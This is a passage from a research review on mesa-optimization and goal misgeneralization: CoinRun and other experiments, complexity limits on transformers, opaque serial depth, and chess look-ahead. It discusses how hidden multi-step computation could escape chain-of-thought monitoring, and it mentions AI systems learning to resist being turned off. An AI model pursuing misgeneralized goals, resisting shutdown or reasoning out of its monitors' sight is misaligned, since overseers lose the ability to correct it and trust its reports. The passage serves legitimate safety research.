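This result requires adding an assumption to the formula, that beyond some point more optimization has little value. Without that assumption, a built-in search that adds 20 bits to every instance doesn't change the best x, because it adds the same amount whatever x is. Suppose N = 40 and nothing above 35 bits improves performance. Without built-in search, the system needs x = 20 to reach 35. With it, x = 0 is more than enough, because heuristics supply 25 bits and the search supplies 20. On a task where better play always brings some reward, a developer shouldn't expect built-in search to remove the incentive for mesa-optimization so completely.

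MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of a game and runs a tree search over it. Hubinger also said on AXRP that he thought mesa-optimization could still arise inside a component of such a system if the programmers had supplied the wrong sort of search for the problem.

### The 2020 exchange about GPT-3

GPT-3 is an ordinary transformer with no hidden state passed between tokens, but a few examples in its prompt could improve its performance while its weights stayed fixed. Earlier research had found that recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning also kept improving after their weights were frozen, and had proposed recurrence as one of three conditions for this. A forum post from 2020 asked why people saw signs of mesa-optimization in those networks but rarely in GPT-3. A recurrent network can carry forward what it has learned, whereas GPT-3 has to reconstruct it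 from the text for each new token. The post argued that if GPT-3 achieves the same results, its lack of recurrence shouldn't be treated as evidence against mesa-optimization.

Hubinger agreed, holding that language modelling as a task has everything necessary to produce mesa-optimizers. To predict what someone will write next, a model has to infer from the prompt what that person is trying to do. Training can't do this for the model, since it updates the weights only after the prediction. He also thought it reasonable to expect more recurrence in future large language models.

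One participant went further, claiming no real difference between a history and a recurrence. A hidden state is a compressed summary of past inputs, so a large and deep enough feed-forward network that receives all those inputs can compute anything the summary contains. A second participant offered a counterexample in which a player thinks of a random number, announces a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble, and later has to reveal the original. A recurrent network can keep the number in its hidden state, but a transformer's history would contain only the scrambled version. The second participant soon withdrew the counterexample, because a transformer could recompute the number if its input also included the random bits used to generate it.

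The equivalence holds only if the model is deep enough. The six-layer maze solver, for example, receives the whole maze at every token but still stops short of the exit unless it writes down its progress. The lack of recurrence therefore doesn't rule out mesa-optimization in GPT-3, but it does limit how long a search can run without producing text. Another possible difference, noted by one participant, is that a recurrent network would control its own memory, whereas GPT-3 doesn't control the history it receives.

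Others doubted that the original observation was evidence of search. The research on recurrent networks used bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing well requires trying the machines and then favouring the best one, so any well-trained network will appear to learn as it plays. One critic compared this to a game-playing network that looks at where the ball is before moving the paddle, and considered the behaviour almost no evidence that the weights encode a search algorithm. The post's author accepted much of this criticism and revised the text to call the research only a small amount of evidence, but still expected misaligned mesa-objectives to be a more common problem than they had previously thought.

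## The view that the internal mechanism matters little

Hobbhahn and Peigné disagree with Hubinger and colleagues about how readily training produces search, but both sides base their arguments on what happens inside the network. Other researchers doubt that this matters much. They think an AI system is dangerous because of what it reliably brings about, and a system that keeps producing the wrong result does the same harm whether it uses search or shortcuts. If they are right, most of the worrying conclusions still hold when the architecture changes. Hobbhahn and Peigné accept part of this in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, where they call it meaningless to ask whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization.

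### Optimization defined by its effects

Alex Flint gives a definition of this sort in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as a closed physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, into a small set of target states despite disturbances. The system includes both the thing that does the optimizing and the thing it acts on. A building site together with its builders qualifies, because the materials can start in almost any arrangement and the builders will repair a wall that a storm knocks down. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it won't return to the bottle if someone knocks it off.

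The definition of an optimizing system does not mention search, objectives or layers. If someone repeatedly moves a maze solver to a different cell mid-route and it still reaches the exit from nearly every cell, the solver and the maze together form an optimizing system. A solver that searches outward cell by cell can pass this test, and so can one with good enough heuristics. A looped network might handle larger mazes than a feed-forward one and so have a wider basin of attraction, but an observer could measure that difference without examining either network's internals.

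One commenter on the post used the definition to restate the argument for AI risk: as AI systems learn to reach more kinds of target, they also learn to withstand more kinds of disturbance, possibly including people who try to turn them off. The commenter saw it as an advantage that this argument relies little on "search" and "mesa-objective". Another reader suggested that a giant predictive model and a separate program that gives it tasks could together be an optimizing system, even if neither was one alone. The same could be true of a network wrapped in a search program.

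Critics thought the definition was too broad. One noted that bacteria spread infection despite disturbances and runaway global warming moves toward higher temperatures, but neither calls for the same precautions as AI. This critic thought the definition left out learning, since an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

Another objection to Flint's definition concerned time. To minimize (x − 3)², one program can start anywhere and take small steps towards 3. Another can set the derivative, 2(x − 3), to zero and output 3 immediately. The second program also looks like an optimizer, but it doesn't move gradually towards a target. A single forward pass raises a similar difficulty, so the definition fits a network that acts over many steps better than one that gives a single answer.

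*Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, also attributes the danger to an AI system's ability to strongly optimize its environment, but treats the exact definition of optimization as an open research problem. It warns that people may be unable to tell in practice whether a given system meets even a good formal definition.

### Goals without tidy search

The reader of *Clarifying mesa-optimization* who expected general-purpose problem-solving circuits was only somewhat interested in how much mesa-optimization a network does, and cared more about "what kinds of cognitive work is being done, and how, and towards what ends". The mechanism still matters on this view, since the reader wants to know "how" the work is done, but no conclusion depends on whether the network is called a "mesa-optimizer".

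A thought experiment from another forum discussion makes a similar point with three prisoners. Alice has a simple utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, while Bob and Carol are ordinary people. Alice and Bob are both very likely to attempt a breakout, but Carol isn't. Five layers of security, each 90% reliable, will hold Carol with a probability of 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, if the layers fail independently. Alice or Bob would arrange for all five to fail at once. Alice would find a plan somewhat sooner, but she and Bob are nearly as hard to hold as each other, so Bob's messier motives offer the prison little protection. Planning still matters in the example, because it separates Bob from Carol. Its author thought the question was whether explicit optimization for a wrong goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour.

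Humans may not be mesa-optimizers in the strict sense either, since much of what they do involves no explicit comparison of options. One participant in a discussion of this problem was happy to stop describing agents as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a trained agent's own goals will generally differ from the reward that shaped it. That claim fits humans well.

### Why hard tasks might produce optimizers in any architecture

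The commenter who restated the risk argument also argued that general AI built by deep learning would have to contain an optimizer. Deep learning needs so many examples that developers couldn't train a system to a human level on each task people do separately. If deep learning still produces a system with human-level generality, it must have created something that can work out new tasks for itself. The commenter used "optimizer" loosely to mean a computation that does reasoning, and disliked the 2019 definition.

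A related argument starts from the difficulty of language. If predicting text well is too hard without behaving somewhat like an agent, then good predictions are evidence of something agent-like inside the model. The participant who made this argument thought it applied whenever a relatively weak learning algorithm is applied to a relatively hard task, largely regardless of which algorithm or task. They found it very unclear how much weight the argument deserved.

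Both arguments concern what a system must contain if it is highly capable, not which architectures can become that capable. If feed-forward networks turned out to need far more training than recurrent ones to reach the same level of capability, architecture would still affect when the problem arises.

### Goal misgeneralization

The best evidence for this view comes from agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200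 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its network was feed-forward, because Langosco and colleagues had removed the recurrent part from an existing game-playing design. The reward had been correct throughout. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the experiment and stresses that this failure can occur even if developers specify their goal perfectly.

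Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test that relies only on behaviour. It compares the probability p_agt(τ) that something pursuing a goal would take the same path τ as the system, averaged over possible goals, with the probability p_dev(τ) that a "device", a fixed rule for reacting to observations, would take it, averaged over possible rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

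The researchers tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, scoring each explanation by −log p, where a lower score means a better fit. After the goal had moved, paths that went efficiently to its old position scored 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so they count as goal-directed. Paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route scored 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, which slightly favours the device explanation. The calculation does not use a network's internals, but the researchers say it quickly becomes impractical in large and complex environments.

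In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with an agent that passed each image through convolutional layers and then through an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They averaged over ten training runs and tested on 1,000 episodes. The agent again ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. When the researchers made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting the coin by accident.

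The two experiments therefore found the same failure with and without recurrence, but they weren't designed as a comparison. The training algorithms differed, and Shah and colleagues used about 100 million training levels, compared with 100,000 in the other experiment. A more basic problem is that the coin's position never varied in training, so neither network was rewarded for pursuing the coin rather than the end of the level. A fairer test would move the coin in a small share of the training levels and measure how large that share must be before each network learns to follow it.

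Shah and colleagues found similar failures in systems that work quite differently. They gave Gopher, a transformer with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" Another agent, which kept learning as it acted and had no separate training phase, earned reward by chopping down trees. It became good at chopping before it learned to chop sustainably, and it usually cleared the whole forest in the meantime. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out for good.

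They also described a simple flight-booking assistant that does search explicitly. It gives each available flight a score and books the one with the highest. Alice's true preferences are

score = −(cost) − 5 × (stops) − 3 × (night),

where night is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The assistant sees only her past choices and learns

score = (cost) − 5 × (stops) + 2 × (night).

In one of those choices, Alice took a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a night flight with one stop costing 4. She scores them −10 and −12, and the assistant scores them 9 and 1, so both prefer the first. If the options were instead a non-stop day flight costing 3 and a non-stop night flight costing 8, Alice would score them −3 and −11 and take the day flight. The assistant would score them 3 and 10 and book the night flight. Its search works perfectly, but it books the wrong flight because its examples fit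 more than one way of scoring flights.

For this reason Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, and their definition requires neither search nor an internal representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues' definition is so broad, however, that they count a skin-cancer classifier that reacted to rulers in the photographs, though few people would describe the classifier as pursuing a goal.

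The successful remedies support the view too, since they changed the training data and not the network. In Langosco's version of CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In Shah's version, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Variety helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, because the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

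*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) continues in this direction by comparing training distributions and methods. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study that varies recurrence or built-in search and measures how often goals misgeneralize. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) comes closest. It compares four families of language models and finds that a pattern of internal activity taken from Gemma or Qwen can suppress misaligned behaviour in other families. This suggests that some misalignment is similar across models, but Gemma, Qwen and Llama are all transformers, and the study doesn't test recurrence or search.

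*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reason to expect internal design to matter. It studies agents that propose their own targets and plan how to reach them. A component that estimates whether a target is feasible can reject bad ones, which the paper says reduces goal misgeneralization. The paper presents this as a connection to its work, which was not designed around goal misgeneralization.

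### What the mechanism still decides

Training data can be consistent with several goals, and something must determine which one the network learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the images, the network or the training method.

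The CoinRun agent gives stronger evidence. Its "actor" chose moves and its "critic" estimated future reward, and both used the same convolutional layers. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Two parts of one system had learned different wrong goals from the same experience, which the researchers attribute to different inductive biases. Architecture might therefore influence which wrong goal a system learns, even if every architecture can learn one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account can't predict whether training will produce the intended goal.

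The permeable wall also shows a limit of describing goals by behaviour. Until the researchers changed the wall, "move right" and "reach the wall" predicted the same actions. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic. If ten such features can each take two values, developers could test all 1,024 combinations, but forty features would give about a trillion, too many to test. Someone who knew how the system chose its actions could predict its behaviour in untested cases.

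A defender of the effects-based view can reply that a difference in mechanism matters only if it eventually affects behaviour. That is true, but developers need to know about some behaviour before it happens. The view is more convincing as an account of what makes a system harmful than as a way to predict whether a particular system will be harmful.

The internal mechanism also affects how far ahead a system can plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent with one component that predicts the results of actions and another that scores them. Better predictions would normally help the agent in new situations, but if the scores are systematically wrong, they make it more competent at reaching the wrong goal. An architecture that allows longer planning could have the same effect, so the same wrong goal might be much more dangerous in one network than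 in another.

Architecture affects where researchers should look for a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines how a Qwen-2.5 model, an ordinary transformer, keeps to a goal over a long text. The model has 64 layers, and its goal can be put into words only after layer 40. Each time attention passes the result from one token to the next, it takes at least one layer, so the model could pass the goal along for at most 64 − 40 = 24 tokens. Instead, the model seems to recompute the goal frequently by rereading the part of the text that describes the task. A network that passed a hidden state between tokens wouldn't need to do this, so a monitoring method that relied on the rereading could miss that network's goal.

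## How much hidden step-by-step computation each architecture allows

Hobbhahn and Peigné argue that a forward pass has too few steps for clean search, and the toy model from Hubinger and colleagues caps how much a network can optimize while it runs. Neither group says how many steps a particular design provides. If recurrence barely raises that number, conclusions about today's transformers should mostly hold after a change of design, but if it raises the number a thousandfold, the heuristics view loses one of its main arguments. Complexity theorists have proved some limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how much sequential computation a model can do before it writes any human-readable text.

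### Problems that need one step after another

A transformer processes all the positions in a text at once, but it must run its layers in order. This suits problems that can be split among many workers. To add 1,000 numbers, 500 people can each add a pair, then 250 can each add two of the results, and so on until the total is ready after ten rounds. Extra workers help much less with a long list of true-or-false statements that depend on earlier ones, such as "line 40 is true if line 39 is false and line 12 is true". In the worst case, each line depends on the one before it, and nobody knows a general way to avoid working through them in order.

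*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of simple logic gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a total number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine, which reads symbols one at a time and updates a small memory, is probably outside TC⁰, as is deciding whether a route exists through a maze with one-way doors.

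Writing intermediate steps relaxes the limit by an amount that depends on the number of steps. For an input of n tokens, a number of steps proportional to log n still isn't enough to solve the one-way maze. About n steps allow a transformer to simulate any finite-state machine, and about n² are enough to solve the maze. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The results about what transformers can do assume slight changes to the standard transformer.

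*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a transformer that computes one logic gate per forward pass. The transformer looks up the gate's two inputs among the earlier tokens and writes the result as the next token, so a chain of T tokens can imitate a circuit of about T gates. Very short chains add almost nothing in theory, because a parallel network could check every possible chain at once. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, can form only 1,024 different chains.

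The researchers also trained small transformers on several such tasks. One task was combining a sequence of rearrangements of five items, which is like following a ball under five shuffled cups. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing, but the transformers did well when they could write out the partial results. As a control, the researchers supplied the same partial results as extra training labels without letting the network feed them back into its input. That didn't solve the task, so the chain seems to have helped by providing more sequential steps, not just more information during training.

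### How far the theorems reach

These limits are asymptotic, so they imply that a network of fixed depth will fail once the input is long enough, but they don't specify that length. Most also rest on conjectures that few complexity theorists doubt but nobody has proved, such as the claim that TC⁰ is smaller than the class that contains the cup-shuffling problem.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit, without relying on any unproven conjecture, for a task that chains together as many functions as the transformer has layers. The theorem applies when the product of the model's attention heads, dimension and bits of precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the input length in tokens and L is the number of layers. For one layer, the exponent is 1/16, so even a product of 10 would require an input of at least 10¹⁶ tokens. For two layers, the exponent is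 1/256 and the input would need at least 10²⁵⁶ tokens. The result matters to theorists but doesn't show where a real model would fail.

The conclusions are also easy to overstate. TC⁰ circuits can add many long numbers together, as Li and colleagues point out, so the TC⁰ limit doesn't rule out multi-digit addition by constant-depth transformers. Yet the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) lists such addition among the things these transformers can't compute.

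*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough both to simulate finite-state machines and to decide whether two points in a network are connected. In the maze, for example, a solver could record which pairs of open cells are within reach of each other, instead of spreading one cell per layer. If a is within two steps of b, and b is within two steps of c, then a is within four steps of c. Each layer could therefore double the distance covered, starting from one step. Four layers would cover 16 steps, enough to find the exit nine steps away, and six would cover 64.

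The drawback is that the network must be wider for larger mazes, because the number of ordered pairs of open cells grows quickly. This maze has 13 open cells and so 169 pairs, while one with 10,000 open cells would have 100 million. But a wide enough network could fit much more search into a few layers than one step per layer. The reader's objection to the knapsack prediction therefore holds only if it counts just the steps that the network can't do in parallel.

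### Measuring opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much reasoning a particular model could do outside its chain of thought. It also cites a 1987 result that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve the general problem of planning when actions have uncertain results. The paper suggests that a network of limited depth would therefore struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

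Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a network's depth by breaking it into small operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of the resulting circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, and the depth of the network is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. The size limit rules out a huge table of precomputed answers, which would be shallow for its size. This measure is more complicated than counting layers, but it avoids disagreements about what a layer is and accounts for some layers doing more sequential work than others.

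Some points in the computation are readable, such as the tokens a model writes. If f_u is the function that computes a readable point u from the readable points before it, then

opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(f_u) over all readable points u.

A small network might have one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

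| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2 because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. With eight neurons in each hidden layer, each of these four-number additions would become an eight-number addition with a depth of 3, for a total depth of 11. Doubling the width therefore adds little depth, while adding a layer increases the total by that layer's full depth.

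For Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, both at the maximum input length. The smaller model has 26 layers and the larger has 62, so each layer contributes roughly 170 to 190 steps. Input length matters much less, since doubling it adds only 8 steps in the smaller model.

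All these figures are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function and finding the shallowest is probably intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also built an automatic calculator, which takes seconds instead of hours but gives bounds about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. Redwood Research later reduced the bound for the smallest Gemma model to 1,954 by allowing more powerful operations and arranging them more efficiently. Two models' figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

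Differences in model size and input length can also distort these comparisons. The calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each token uses only a few of the many specialized blocks ("experts") in a layer, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower, but the experts themselves may explain little of the difference. The mixture-of-experts example had 28 layers and an input of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers, a maximum input of about 128,000 tokens, and greater width. Dividing each depth by the number of layers reduces the ratio between them from 2.8 to 1.6.

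### How depth grows with the design

The measure is more useful for comparing designs, because the differences between them can be far larger than these uncertainties. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the network and T the number of tokens. In latent chain of thought, a model feeds its final hidden state back in as its next input instead of writing a token. A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises the draft over several rounds. The looped case follows Redwood Research, and the others follow Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

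| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Longest path without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) | Once up through the layers |
| Looped transformer with k rounds | k × L × (log T + log D) | k times up through the layers |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | Up through the layers and along the text |
| Latent chain of thought with C thoughts | C × L × (log T + log D) | Up through the layers and back to the bottom, C times |
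| Persistent memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D | From one use of the model to the next |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | L × (log T + log D) | One revision of the draft |

If we ignore the logarithms and count each layer as one step, a 32-layer transformer can take 32 hidden steps in one forward pass. Looping the layers four times raises this to 128, and 1,000 latent thoughts raise it to 32,000. An ordinary transformer that writes 1,000 tokens also runs 32,000 steps in sequence, but after every 32 steps it has to pass its progress through a readable token to use the lower layers again.

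The recurrent network in the table allows only about 1,032 steps over 1,000 tokens, because a path through it can move up a layer or on to the next token but never back to a lower layer. Some recurrent designs are even shallower. Mamba updates a hidden state token by token, but a mathematically equivalent calculation processes the text in parallel with a logarithmic increase in depth. Redwood Research therefore counts it as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

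Looping can also add only modest depth. Running 60 layers twice gives roughly the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, and OpenAI's chief scientist says that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. However, transformers keep a cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens, and if all the rounds of a looped model share one cache, the first round on a new token can read what the last round computed for the previous token. The longest hidden path then grows with the length of the text.

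Hobbhahn and Peigné's caveat about "more recurrence" covers changes of very different sizes. Two loops only double the number of steps, while a thousand latent thoughts give a network far more steps than ordinary scaling would.

The text diffusion entry depends on what the model passes between drafts. Some of these models pass hidden numbers along with the text from one draft to the next, which makes them much deeper by Redwood's count.

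### The full-bandwidth transformer

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental transformer from August 2026 that writes ordinary text but also passes its final hidden state from each token to the next. This state is a list of 1,536 numbers, whereas a token from the model's vocabulary of 100,352 carries less than 17 bits of information.

Their design blends the list with the token it produced:

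next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e).

Here h is the top-layer state for the previous token, e is the list of numbers that represents the token just written, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

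Training such a link exactly would mean processing a text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues instead ran the whole text through the model more than once, each time shifting the hidden states from the previous pass one position to the right. They added the extra passes only after the first 75% of training. When they trained with at most two passes, the feedback became unstable over more passes. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches kept it stable for 30 passes.

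The largest models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, the version with the most additional training compute scored 68.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with feedback off and 70.7% with it on. A second pass over the prompt raised the score to 73.1%. An ordinary transformer scored 68.4% after the same number of tokens and 70.1% after a trillion. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, feedback helped consistently only after instruction tuning. On HumanEval, a coding test, the ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens still scored slightly higher.

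Before instruction tuning, the feedback also often shortened the model's written reasoning. Wang and colleagues had predicted this because the hidden state can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to write down. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning or with worked examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that examples written by ordinary models taught the model to write out every step again.

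Wang and colleagues' design belongs among the high-depth designs, even though they say it adds no asymptotic depth during decoding. The two claims concern different paths. An ordinary transformer with L layers already needs about T × L sequential steps to write T tokens, because each token depends on the one before, and the new link leaves that total unchanged. The ordinary path passes through a readable token after every L steps, but the new link adds a second path that bypasses the tokens. The opaque depth therefore rises from about L to T × L. For their 24-layer model, 1,000 tokens would allow 24,000 hidden steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a model's chain of thought harder to monitor.

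Their measurements suggest that the model used little of this depth. They tried to reconstruct the model's internal cache from the finished text of four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens. Three passes, each covering the whole text in parallel, reproduced the cache to within about 1.2%. The reconstructed cache gave the same most likely next token as the original at 99.88% of positions. Three passes amount to 72 layer-steps, while the design allowed roughly 10,000. So most of what the model carried forward over long distances must have been recoverable from the text.

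The training may explain this, since three passes teach the model to use hidden information over only two token steps. A larger model, or one trained with reinforcement learning to solve long problems, might learn to rely on longer hidden chains. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a trained model uses all the depth its architecture permits.

### Deciding what counts as readable

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which points are counted as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user but suggest two tests. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at a given point. The other is whether training shaped that content to resemble human writing, without strong pressure in another direction.

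A Redwood Research paper, expanded from a September 2026 blog post, builds on the second test. It defines a point as readable if it meets conditions that a developer could check before training begins. The model must have begun there by imitating media that people understand, such as text or code. Its possible outputs there must be tokens that got their meaning from that early training, and developers must not have changed the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data. Training also must not send gradients back through the tokens, since this could turn them into a private code.

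Latent thoughts fail these conditions, as do blends of several tokens and new symbols that a model learns to use for its own reasoning. Weight updates during a single run also count as hidden computation, but ordinary training between runs doesn't. Under the definition, tokens still count as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the chain of thought turns into gibberish, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning. Redwood accepted this so that developers could calculate the depth in advance.

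For an ordinary transformer with L layers, width d and an input of S tokens, Redwood gives the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. Suppose the 32-layer model has a width of 4,096 and an input of 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Four loops would raise this to about 10,500, and 1,000 latent thoughts to about 2.6 million. Redwood found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought above 17,000.

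Depth in these models has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token, so a model with 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers keep dividing it between size and data as they do now, depth will increase by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. On that trend, the "few steps" premise behind the heuristics view would weaken only gradually unless developers change the design.

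Two recent models depart from the trend. Kimi-K3 is deeper because it uses a form of recurrent attention, which Redwood considers somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is deeper largely because it repeatedly rescales small tables of numbers. Each rescaling adds about 100 steps, and there are two in each of 61 layers, for a total of about 12,200 steps. Each rescaling works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it couldn't carry out any dangerous reasoning. Redwood considers it a flaw in its definition that these steps count.

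### Depth without search, and search without depth

The DeepSeek case shows that a long computation needn't involve comparing options. A model with 32,000 hidden steps could also spend all of them refining a single answer, as Vendrov's argument about how much computation search takes would suggest. The theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. In their experiments, Li and colleagues wrote out the correct intermediate steps and trained the transformers to reproduce them, so the transformers didn't invent their chains of thought.

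NicholasKees and janus argued that search can also be shallow, describing a search that halves the options at each step. A wide enough network could score 1,024 chess moves or plans at the same time and pick the best in ten rounds of pairwise comparison. Whether trained networks run such a search depends on their weights and activations, and can't be determined by counting steps.

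## Whether feed-forward networks already search or optimize internally

Researchers look for search inside a network by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. If a probe, a small classifier trained on a chess network's activations, can identify the move that a player should make next turn, the network represents that move but might not use it. If changing those activations changes the network's choice, the network does use it. To search, the network would also have to evaluate several possibilities and choose between them based on the results. Few experiments have tested whether networks do this.

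### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, normally combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. A single forward pass gives a probability for every legal move.

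The researchers wanted positions that simple heuristics would get wrong. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, discarded those that a weaker Leela network could solve, and kept about 22,500 that the stronger network solved. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move.

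They tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the player's second move would land, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the two squares where the player's moves land, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

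One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first move. Setting this single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Stopping these heads from passing on the consequences of the later move reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. A probe identified the later move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

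This is good evidence that the network uses future moves rather than merely representing them. But Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several, so they call their finding look-ahead rather than search. Their puzzles also favoured look-ahead. Leela's training may favour it too, because the network learns to predict how often a tree search visited each move, and learning parts of a search could help it do that.

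### Several lines of play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested more directly whether the network compares continuations. Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good continuations, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the later move in one continuation often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other.

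A comparison would produce this result, but there is a simpler explanation. The network's probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the score of one move raises the probability of the other even if no earlier layer compares them. The experiment does show, for two continuations in the same position, that the score of a first move can depend on what follows it.

Cruz also found effects from moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the seventh had only a weak effect. The opponent's replies had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, although probes could find some information about them. This leaves a gap in the case for search, because a chess search has to account for the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues had noticed the same gap and suggested that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious.

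The mechanism varied with the position, as Hobbhahn and Peigné had expected. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate than in those that didn't. Another head was more active in positions without checkmate. But the layer-12 head handled similar patterns different numbers of moves ahead, which suggests a more general mechanism than a separate shortcut for each case. Cruz couldn't determine whether the behaviour was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

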